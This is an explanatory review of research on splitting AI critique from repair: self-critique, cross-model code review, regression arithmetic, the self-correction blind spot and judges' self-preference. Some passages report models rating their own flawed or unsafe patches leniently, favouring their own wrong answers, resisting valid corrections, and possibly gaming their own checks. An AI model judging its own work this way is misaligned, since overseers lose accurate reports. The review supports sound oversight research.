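# Using different AI models to find flaws and to fix them

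## What does it mean to split diagnosis from remedy?

Large language models often make mistakes in the text and code they generate, so developers tend to pass a model's output through further model calls before anyone relies on it. One call may ask for a list of problems and another for a corrected version. Programming tools routinely have one model write a change to a codebase, then have the same model or a different one review it before it is merged.

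Such pipelines contain three roles. The *author* is the model that produced the work under review, the *critic* looks for flaws and describes them, and the *fixer* repairs the work. When one model fills all three roles, its criticism is called *self-critique*. Review by a model other than the author is called *cross-model review*, but the term is ambiguous because in many studies the reviewer also writes the repair. Splitting diagnosis from remedy means giving the critic's and fixer's jobs to different models, or at least measuring the two jobs separately.

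### The steps between a draft and a repair

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the author writes a loop over `range(1, n)`. That range stops at n − 1. This off-by-one error makes the function return 10 instead of 15 for n = 5.

The first step is to produce the draft. The next is detection, which requires only a yes-or-no verdict on whether the function is wrong. Locating and explaining the flaw requires more detail, in this case that the loop ends one number early because Python excludes the upper limit. The explanation leads to a prescription (change the limit to n + 1), and a model then has to make the edit. Finally, a model, a person or a test determines whether to accept the new version or keep the old one. Calling the function with n = 5 would settle it here, but many tasks have no such test.

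One of these steps can succeed while another fails. A critic may correctly flag the function but wrongly identify the starting value as the error, so the fixer starts the loop at 0 and the total stays at 10. A fixer may also succeed without any diagnosis, by replacing the loop with n(n + 1)/2. This is *re-solving*, or doing the task afresh instead of using the draft, and it gets the same final score as a successful correction.

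Diagnosis covers detecting and explaining a flaw, and remedy covers making the edit. Prescription, which means saying what edit to make, falls between the two. Many critics prescribe as well as diagnose, so a fixer often receives an instruction along with the explanation.

### Origins in a single model

Researchers first drew these distinctions inside one model. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, write a critique, judge whether a critique was valid, and rewrite an answer with or without a critique. They mainly wanted to help people check summaries, and labellers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws. Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used self-critique at Anthropic to make training data.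 A model criticised its own harmful answer against a written principle and rewrote it, and the researchers then trained a model on the rewrites. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) showed that a loop of critique and revision could work without extra training. One model generated an output, gave itself feedback and refined the output for up to four rounds, and scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks.

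Results in both of the later papers hint that finding and fixing flaws are separate abilities. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, large models did about as well. Their 52-billion-parameter model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. In Madaan and colleagues' tests on mathematics, however, the lack of a diagnosis limited the fixes. Gains were at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. Once an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose above 5 points.

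### Why bring in a second model

Part of the motivation is that people can check only so much AI output. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, warn that AI systems write more code than people can thoroughly check. By October 2025, OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. The limits of human checking also affect training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback steers a model by people's ratings of its output, so it can only be as good as those ratings. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critic models to help people rate code more accurately.

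Scale explains why overseers want a model as critic, but that critic could be the same model that did the work. The argument for using a different model is that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had when producing it. GitHub, the code-hosting company, made this argument when it introduced a cross-model reviewer, saying that a model checking its own work relies on the same training data and techniques. For example, if a model's training left it unclear about where Python ranges end, rereading a loop it wrote may not help.

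A separate critic may not be necessary. Saunders and colleagues point out that recognising an error is often easier than avoiding it, so a model could catch mistakes that it still makes. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, and Trębacz and colleagues still found the reviews useful. When the model had written the whole change, 46% of review comments led to a further edit, compared with 53% when people had written it. Trębacz and colleagues also watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks, a risk that a separate critic might reduce.

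### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement to build, the same model writes the loop, rereads it and edits it, as in Self-Refine. This offers no protection against a misunderstanding that persists from the draft to the review.

*A second model diagnoses and the author fixes.* The critic reports, for example, that a loop stops early, and the author decides whether to make the edit. GitHub's Copilot command-line assistant works this way. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic comes from a different model family (a developer's line of related models, such as Claude or GPT) and can read the codebase but not change it. For each problem, it gives the issue, the impact and a concrete suggested change, and the main agent decides what to do. An update from GitHub (2026) made the pairing work in both directions, so GPT sessions get a Claude critic and Claude sessions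 get a GPT-5.5 critic. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division to train critics. The author model revises its answer using each critique, and the critic's reward rises with how often a judge model prefers the revision to the original.

If the model that wrote the code also makes the edits, it can reject the reviewer's complaints. It can ignore a mistaken complaint about an `n + 1` it had a good reason for, but it can just as easily ignore a correct complaint about a wrong `n`.

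*A second model diagnoses and fixes.* The reviewer receives the task and the faulty function and returns a finished one. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on competitive programming problems. The reviewer had instructions to look for bugs and then output only a final program, either the original if it was correct or an improved version if it wasn't. Because the reviewer wrote no explanation, the output doesn't show whether it found the bug in the loop or simply wrote its own function.

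A third model can fix a draft that one model wrote and another checked. *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback* (Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes such a pipeline for document summaries. A Llama 2 model wrote the summary, and MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, marked each sentence that the source document did not support. For each marked sentence, a different model explained the error and suggested a correction, and a fixer then edited the whole summary. In some versions the researchers trained separate copies of a Llama model as critic and fixer, while in others GPT-4 did both jobs. The developer can choose a suitable model for each step, but the fixer neither wrote the draft nor found the flaw, so it depends heavily on the critic's feedback.

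### Counting fixes and breakages

A repair step can do damage in any of these arrangements. Take a correct version of the function, with `range(1, n + 1)`. A critic that mistakes the `+ 1` for an overrun raises a false alarm, and an obedient fixer deletes it. Turning correct work into incorrect work is a *regression*, and whether a review step is worthwhile depends on how regressions compare with repairs:

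**Net gain = (1 − a)·d·f − a·e·b**

Here a is the author's accuracy, the share of drafts that are already correct. The critic flags a share d of the flawed drafts, and the fixer repairs a share f of those. The critic also wrongly flags a share e of the correct drafts (the false-alarm rate), and the repair step breaks a share b of those. The first product is the fraction of all tasks repaired, and the second is the fraction broken.

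The following figures are invented to show the arithmetic. In each case, d = 0.6, f = 0.5, e = 0.1 and b = 0.4, and only the author changes.

| Per 100 tasks | Author 70% accurate | Author 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts | 30 | 10 |
| Flawed drafts flagged | 18 | 6 |
| Flawed drafts fixed | 9 | 3 |
| Correct drafts | 70 | 90 |
| False alarms | 7 | 9 |
| Correct drafts broken | 2.8 | 3.6 |
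| **Net gain** | **+6.2** | **−0.6** |

The same critic and fixer help the weaker author but slightly harm the stronger one, because a better author leaves fewer flaws to fix and more correct work that the fixer could damage. At these rates, using the critic and fixer stops helping once the author reaches about 88% accuracy.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the exact identity behind this formula. Its two rates, the share of failures corrected and the share of successes corrupted, correspond to d·f and e·b. To break even, the correction rate must be a/(1 − a) times the corruption rate. That factor is 3 when the author model is 75% accurate and 19 when it is 95% accurate. At 95%, a repair step that breaks more than one in 19 correct drafts lowers overall accuracy even if it repairs every flawed one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reaches the same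 equation in a study of 29 open-weight models revising their own answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had already separated a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to repair wrong ones.

Splitting each rate in two shows which model is responsible for a failure. The critic determines d and e. The fixer mostly determines f and b, although a clear explanation should raise f, and an author with a veto can lower b by refusing bad advice. When one reviewer silently rewrites the draft, an experimenter can measure only the products d·f and e·b. Comparing accuracy before and after gives even less information. Reitich gives the example of a published test in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 mathematics problems and the number correct fell from 191 to 183. Those totals fit either eight breakages and no repairs or 17 breakages and nine repairs.

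The formula treats d and f as fixed while a changes, but they may well change too. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips, which a second look can often repair, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's. If that pattern is general, the right-hand column of the table is too optimistic. The formula also assumes that one breakage exactly cancels one repair. Zhang suggests weighting harm and the cost of the extra call separately. When people read the critic's findings, Trębacz and colleagues would also subtract the time spent checking each one and a penalty for false alarms, which is why they accepted a reviewer that misses somewhat more bugs but makes fewer spurious comments.

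### What a fair test has to control

A positive net gain shows that the extra step helped, but an experiment needs several comparisons to show that using a *different* model was the reason.

One is equal compute, because a second model adds a second round of processing, and the author might have used the same resources just as well. In an early version of this check, Saunders and colleagues found that sampling eight fresh answers and keeping the best was roughly as effective as refining one answer with a well-chosen critique. In *The More the Better?* (2026), a team of agents on a financial review task used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single agent. The team caught more defects on three of four models but raised more false alarms on all four, so accuracy averaged over sound and defective items changed by 0.02 or less. The size of the budget can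 also reverse a ranking. In one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), a sequence of agents beat a single agent by 46% to 33% with a budget of 100 tokens but lost by 51% to 55% with 1,000. That study matched the requested budgets because the reported token counts were unreliable.

A test should also include the stronger model working alone, because if the critic is the better programmer, it could write the function itself. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Codex GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the critic, but Claude alone passed 91.4%, at about half the cost per task. Ning, Li and Yu (2026) include this control in *Revision or Re-Solving?* by giving the reviewer the question without the draft.

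A reviewer from another model family normally sees the draft without the conversation that produced it. Comparing it with a model that rereads its own draft in the original conversation therefore changes both the model and the context. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) separates the two by having Claude Opus 4.6 review its own work both in the original session and in a new one, alongside reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. The models only looked for faults and did not fix them. Some reviewers also saw the original request while others did not, so only certain pairs of conditions are comparable. Song cautions that even in the best-matched pairs, changing the model changes the reviewer's skill as well as its independence from the model that wrote the draft.

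An automatic grader has to extract an answer from free text before marking it, and *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that extraction can fail more often on the first answer than on the revision, or the reverse. If the author model wrote a correct function but ran out of tokens before closing the code block, a reviewer that only reprints the function would get credit for a repair. Experimenters can guard against this by counting extraction failures separately.

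Published results often lack some of these comparisons. GitHub reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of difficult coding problems. The announcement gives no score for GPT-5.4 working alone or for Sonnet with a fresh instance of Sonnet as its critic, so the gain could come from using a critic from a different model family, from GPT-5.4's skill, or from any second review.

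## Why do models miss flaws in their own work, and does a fresh conversation help?

A model can miss its own mistake because it lacks the knowledge to recognise the error, in which case another model might do better. It can also have the knowledge but fail to apply it to text it has just written in the same conversation. In that second case, a developer could paste the draft into a new conversation with the same model instead of using another model. GitHub's results lack the comparison needed to test this, in which a fresh instance of Sonnet reviews Sonnet's work.

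### Early tests of self-critique

Hopes for self-critique were high in 2023, after papers on Self-Refine and similar methods reported large gains. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then tested self-critique on reasoning questions. In a single conversation, one model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review still visible.

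The models became less accurate after reviewing their answers. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The first drop is the fall from 191 to 183 correct answers that Reitich used as an example. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds. The largest drops came on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where one round cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them. None of the three wordings of the request they tried on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 raised accuracy.

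Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier papers had found gains. Some researchers had stopped the review loop as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. The model therefore never had a chance to spoil a correct answer, and GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. But someone who has the answer key doesn't need the model's answer. In other papers, the review prompt supplied instructions that the first prompt should have included. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-critique raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task that requires a text to include certain words. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without review and 75.1% with it.

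*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research published up to May 2024, also found no reliable evidence that prompting a model to criticise itself improves its answers on general tasks. Models had more trouble finding flaws than fixing them. They could improve an answer when a code interpreter or a web search revealed what was wrong with it, but they struggled to produce that feedback themselves.

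In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues make an exception for tasks where checking is unusually easy. They accept Saunders and colleagues' view that errors are easier to recognise than to avoid, but only for these tasks. If a user asks for politicians born in New York, for example, the model can check each name separately, which is easier than producing the list. Training could also help, though many of the successful methods needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback.

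### What has changed since

Developers now train some models to check their own work. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over several turns to improve a model's revisions of its own answers, and ReVISE teaches a model when to stop and when to keep refining.

Bilal and colleagues wanted a similar gain without training. Their method samples eight solutions to a mathematics problem and revises each one in four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it, and corrects it based on the criticism. The same model does all three steps under different prompts, and the prompt for the criticism step contains only the problem and the current solution. A majority vote over the eight final answers decides the result.

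The critique contributed little to these results, although they look like a reversal of the earlier findings. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with the full method and 29.6% with the best alternative, in which a separate scoring model picked one of eight samples. When the researchers had the model revise without a critique, it still scored 55.6%, so the critique accounts for 2.4 points of the 28.4-point gain. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 81.6% with the full method, 80.4% without the critique and 81.0% with the best alternative.

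The method also uses far more computation than a simple majority vote. Generating eight solutions and putting each through four rounds of three steps takes 104 model calls, while the vote takes eight. Bilal and colleagues did not test a majority vote that used the same amount of computation. They report that individual corrections were noisy and that voting helped suppress the ones that made solutions worse. The experiment shows that repeated revision and voting can help a small model, but it gives only weak evidence that the model is good at finding its own flaws.

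### The same error in two places

None of these studies shows whether the model lacked the knowledge to find its mistakes or had it but didn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two possibilities.

The experiment starts with a question and a wrong answer, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In one condition, Tsui writes the wrong answer into the model's own turn, as if the model had just produced it, and lets the model continue. In the other, Tsui puts the same wrong answer in the user's message, and the model replies. Neither condition asks for a review. A separate model then grades whether the response reaches the right answer. A model that can correct the user's error evidently has the knowledge it needs, so if it fails to correct the same error in its own turn, something other than missing knowledge must be the cause.

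Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

**Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)**

A value of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and a value of 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own turn. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly answered 65.2% of altered school mathematics problems when the error came from the user, but only 1.9% when it was in the model's own turn. That gives a blind spot of 1 − 0.019/0.652, or about 97%.

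The three problem sets contained 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school problems with a planted reasoning mistake, and 448 solutions with real mistakes by language models. Across 14 open models that answer without extended reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The score depends on the final answer, so it doesn't separate detection from repair, and a model can also get credit by solving the problem again.

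When Tsui added "Wait" after the erroneous text, the average blind spot shrank by 89.3%. On the altered school problems, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% achieved when the error came from the user. "But" and "However" also helped, but raised accuracy only to about 61%. The error was still in the model's own turn, so the models were already able to correct it.

Few closed models let an outsider write text into the model's turn, but Tsui tested two that do. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Even on trivial questions, Sonnet 4 corrected only 42.7% of the errors in its own turn, compared with 99.7% of the user's errors.

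In reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the gap was close to zero and sometimes slightly negative, so the 64.5% average doesn't apply to them. Qwen3-14B can run with or without this reasoning. When the error was in its own turn, it reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without reasoning and 84.3% with it. Adding "Wait" to the version without reasoning raised its rate to 86.8%.

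Another reason not to apply that figure directly to a review pipeline is that most of the errors in this test, such as writing that 1 + 1 is 3, are ones a capable model would rarely make. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small open models had really made, and showed each model its own mistakes in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, so roughly nine in ten of their real mistakes went uncorrected even outside their own turn. Tsui reads these figures as a lower bound on the errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were not asked to look for errors, so a stronger model with a proper review prompt might do much better. Still, the result suggests that a model checking its own work in a new conversation will miss many errors that a more knowledgeable critic could find.

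### Possible causes of the blind spot

Tsui attributes the problem to ordinary training examples, which almost never show a writer making a mistake and then correcting it. People who write example answers submit polished ones. In five common instruction datasets, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets that reasoning models generated, the medians were 30 and 170.

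To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The measure is a ratio, so it would also shrink if the model got worse at correcting users. The model did get a little worse at this. On the school problems, its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was the user's, but rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn. More than 98% of the training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction rather than new mathematics.

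Tsui also recorded two models' internal activations at the last token of each error and calculated the average difference between errors in the model's turn and errors in the user's. Subtracting this difference while Llama processed an error in its own turn raised accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size had no effect. "Wait" barely shifted the activations in this direction, so it appears to work through a different mechanism.

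*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) disputes the emphasis on "Wait". It argues that the word is incidental and that the text's role in the conversation, such as user or assistant, matters most, because a model cannot easily treat its own reasoning as a separate object. The disagreement matters little when choosing a critic, since both accounts predict that moving a draft into a user's message will help.

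Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical cause instead. A disturbance in a model's internal state at one token affects its state at later tokens. Petrova and Vejsiu multiply these step-by-step effects into a single matrix and calculate its spectral radius, ρ, which describes whether repeated application of the matrix makes a disturbance grow or shrink. If ρ is below 1, errors fade and the model can recover. They argue that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is 1 or more. A word like "Wait" then restores self-correction if its relative effect on the internal state, a number κ between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold:

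**κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)**

The two conditions conflict. Wherever the blind spot is supposed to occur, the threshold is zero or negative (at ρ = 1.5 it is −0.2), so any word with any effect should remove it, but Tsui found that some words work much better than others. The proof also treats a user's error as fixed text and a model's error as a disturbance in its internal state, whereas in Tsui's experiment both are fixed text and only the role label differs. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions match measured blind spots to within 3.2%, but a close fit doesn't resolve these problems. Tsui's account has better support, because changing the training data changed the behaviour.

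### Grading work in the conversation that produced it

Tsui's models had to notice an error without being prompted, but in a typical pipeline someone asks the model directly whether its work is good enough. For example, a coding assistant writes a change and then, in the same conversation, is asked whether the change is ready to merge. Using the same conversation is convenient and saves compute because the system can reuse its earlier processing.

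*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how the place where work appears in a conversation affects the rating a model gives it. Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI served as judges. They rated the work, sometimes with a brief explanation, but did not repair it. The researchers analysed only the ratings and approval decisions, so the study covers only the detection of flaws. In the baseline condition, a user's message presented the work to the judge at the start of a new conversation. In the second, the same work appeared as the judge's own previous turn, followed by a request for a rating. In the third, the model produced the work and rated it in a single response.

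One of the tasks was to write patches for real software issues. The researchers checked the judges' ratings against the project's tests, which showed which patches worked. They summarised each judge's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen passing patch higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A judge that rates at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

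When the model rated the patch in a new conversation, its AUROC was 0.99, meaning it put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order. AUROC fell to 0.92 (about 8 wrong pairs in 100) when the patch was the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. These figures come from a single example, not an average over the ten models. The paper's main text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

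The drop in AUROC shows that the judge raised its ratings of some patches more than others, because raising every rating by the same amount would not change the order of the patches. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones, so the bias was largest on the patches a reviewer most needs to catch.

The same pattern appeared when the judges rated safety rather than correctness. In one security setting, they were five times as likely to approve an unsafe code change when the conversation presented it as their own. In some other scenarios, a judge that rated an action as extremely risky in a new conversation gave it a risk score of zero when asked in a follow-up message. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

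### Why "you wrote this" changes so little

Khullar and colleagues found that moving a patch from a user's message to the judging model's own previous turn changed its ratings far more than changing the stated author did. To test whether models go easy on work when told it is theirs, they kept the patch in a user's message and varied only the stated author. Some prompts told the judge that it had written the patch, some credited another model, and others gave no author. For any one judge, the average ratings across these prompts usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

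The large bias appeared only when the patch was in the judge's own previous turn and the judge had really written it. When the researchers put another model's patch there, most of the effect disappeared. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognise their own answers in some way, and they compare the effect to people's commitment to past decisions, but they leave the mechanism to future work. Whatever the cause, deleting a statement of authorship from a review prompt is unlikely to help much if the draft stays in the turn where the model wrote it.

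This makes the problem easy to overlook in testing. Developers often test a judge on stored patches that other models or people wrote. In the patch example, such a test gave an AUROC of 0.99 in both formats that present the work as the judge's own. A developer might then choose to approve anything rated 7 or above, for example, because that cut-off separates good patches from bad ones almost perfectly in the test. But when the judge rates its own patches, more of the bad ones will score 7 or above. A realistic test has to include the judge's own work.

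This finding seems to conflict with Tsui's, which showed a large blind spot even though the planted errors were not the models' own work. The results may differ because Tsui measured whether a model interrupts itself unprompted, while Khullar and colleagues asked directly for a rating. A direct question may be enough to overcome the effect of position when the work is someone else's, but not when it is the model's own.

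Results also differ on whether reasoning helps. The blind spot Tsui found nearly vanished in reasoning models, but Khullar and colleagues saw no consistent change in Claude Sonnet 4's bias when they varied its reasoning budget. A reasoning model that corrects itself well while solving a problem may still judge the finished answer leniently.

Most of these judges would benefit from a fresh conversation, which is easy to start. But self-preference bias, in which a judge rates its own output higher than it deserves, could persist because the style of the text stays the same.

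### Looking for errors in a fresh conversation

A critic must say where a flaw is and what is wrong, which is harder than giving a single numerical rating. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a new conversation helps with this task. The reviewers listed problems but did not fix them, so this study, too, tests only the finding of flaws.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 10 pieces of Python code, 10 technical tutorials and 10 presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each piece then received five planted errors, for a total of 150. One error made a function for counting business days treat Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

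Song scored each list of findings by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of findings that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 is high only when both are high.

| Where the review took place | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with the work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | **28.6%** | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
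| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | **27.1%** | 25.7, 28.6 |
| New session, with the work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | **23.8%** | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Original session, second review after seeing the first | 21.0% | 22.7% | **21.7%** | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

The new session beat a single review in the original session by only 1.5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). It was significantly better only than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), which mostly added noise. For a developer who wants another review, a new session is therefore a better choice than the original one.

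The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that the new session beat all three alternatives, but Song withdrew that claim after checking the records. In one run of about 30 single reviews in the original session, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files, so they might not be real model output. Excluding that run removes the new session's significant advantage over two of the alternatives, a single review in the original session and a new session that also has the original request.

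Even the best condition, review in a new session, found on average only 1.4 of the five planted errors per piece, among 4.5 problems listed. The scoring may explain part of this. Song's automatic matcher counts real but unplanned defects as false alarms. It also compares findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, although the reviews in new sessions were in English and those in the original session were in Korean. This mismatch could have hidden part of the new session's advantage, but English may also have helped the model reason better, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

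According to Song's run logs, Claude inserted the planted errors in separate sessions rather than making them while writing the work. Khullar and colleagues found that models are less lenient when the material isn't really their own, so a test with natural mistakes might show a larger benefit from a new session. It would also be a better guide to practice.

### How much is left for a second model

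Song later gave the same 30 pieces to models from other developers, which allows a rough estimate of how much of a second model's advantage comes from the new conversation. The closest match to Claude's review in a new session is the review by GPT-5.4, which was also given only the work. Song reports an F1 of 32.1% for GPT-5.4.

Moving from one review in the original session to GPT-5.4 therefore raises F1 by 5.0 points, from 27.1% to 32.1%. A new session with Claude accounts for 1.5 of those points, or about 30%. Starting from a second review in the original session, the gain is 10.4 points, and the new session accounts for 6.9 of them, or about two-thirds. These shares are only a guide, because the difference between GPT-5.4 and Claude in a new session was not statistically significant. Switching to a weaker critic added nothing further. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same material, scored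 27.0%, slightly below Claude in a new session.

When a model rates finished work, starting a new conversation can provide nearly all the possible improvement. In the patch example from Khullar and colleagues, it brought AUROC back to 0.99, which leaves a second model almost no room to do better.

Using another model helps more when the aim is to find as many errors as possible. In Song's main comparison, two reviews by Claude in separate new sessions found a combined 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found a combined 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer rather than its difference from Claude.

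## Do judges favour their own output, and do authors resist corrections?

Self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to overrate its own output, may persist when the model judges that output in a new conversation. In a review pipeline, a judge choosing between its own draft and another model's revision might keep the draft even when the revision is better, and an author that has to approve a critic's corrections might reject valid ones. Most of the research concerns the first case, and in those studies models score or compare finished answers but don't repair them.

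### A preference can be deserved

A strong model may pick its own answer because that answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from open-ended questions. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it chose its own 52.3% of the time. Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, and a panel of three other models chose them 54.5% of the time. Compared with the panel, Qwen if anything underrated its own answers, although it chose them slightly more often than Llama did.

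Measuring the bias therefore requires an independent standard of quality, but human ratings are slow and noisy, answer keys exist only for some tasks, and a panel of models can have its own biases.

### What the early studies found

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one written by the model itself and the other by another model or a person. In one test the model was asked to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own work 73.5% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own summaries. The better the models recognised their summaries, the more strongly they preferred them. On one of the two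 datasets, swapping the authorship labels also made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switch to the summary labelled as their own. The study had no human ratings to show which summaries were better.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% where they preferred its rival's. Part of this gap could arise without bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, so it was usually the better one. Because human votes are noisy, it may also have been better in some of the 278 it lost.

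Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favour their own output because it is familiar. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model, as its own output tends to be. Most of the judges tested gave higher ratings to low-perplexity text, whether or not they had written it. But the researchers could not test the explanation on GPT-4, which had shown the largest bias, because OpenAI's models did not expose the necessary probabilities.

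Later evidence counts against familiarity as the only cause of self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each judge. If familiarity were the only cause, self-preference should have vanished there. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a set of health questions. The bias was stronger for outputs that the judge recognised as its own, which fits Panickssery and colleagues' account better.

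*Pride and Prejudice*, a 2024 paper by Xu, Zhu and colleagues, reported that a model's bias towards its own output grows when it refines that output in translation, constrained writing and reasoning tasks.

### Separating bias from quality

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: competition mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions and short programs. Eleven models each judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents. To separate bias from quality, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. They called a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was not.

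Strong models were usually right when they preferred their own answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. The second figure matters more for a review pipeline, since a review can only improve drafts that are wrong. Across the eleven judges, the more accurate models tended to choose their own answers more often when those answers were wrong.

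*Beyond the Surface* seems to point the other way, with smaller models showing more bias. It measures bias as the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself minus the share that the panel awards to it. With Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent, the difference was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen2.5 judge with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion.

### Favouritism or guesswork

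The two results are easier to reconcile if some of the judges were guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that answered a question wrongly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. Some of its votes for its own answer would then be guesses. Their control replaces the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the opponent's, and measures

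**Excess = P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)**

On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, a difference of 23.3 points.

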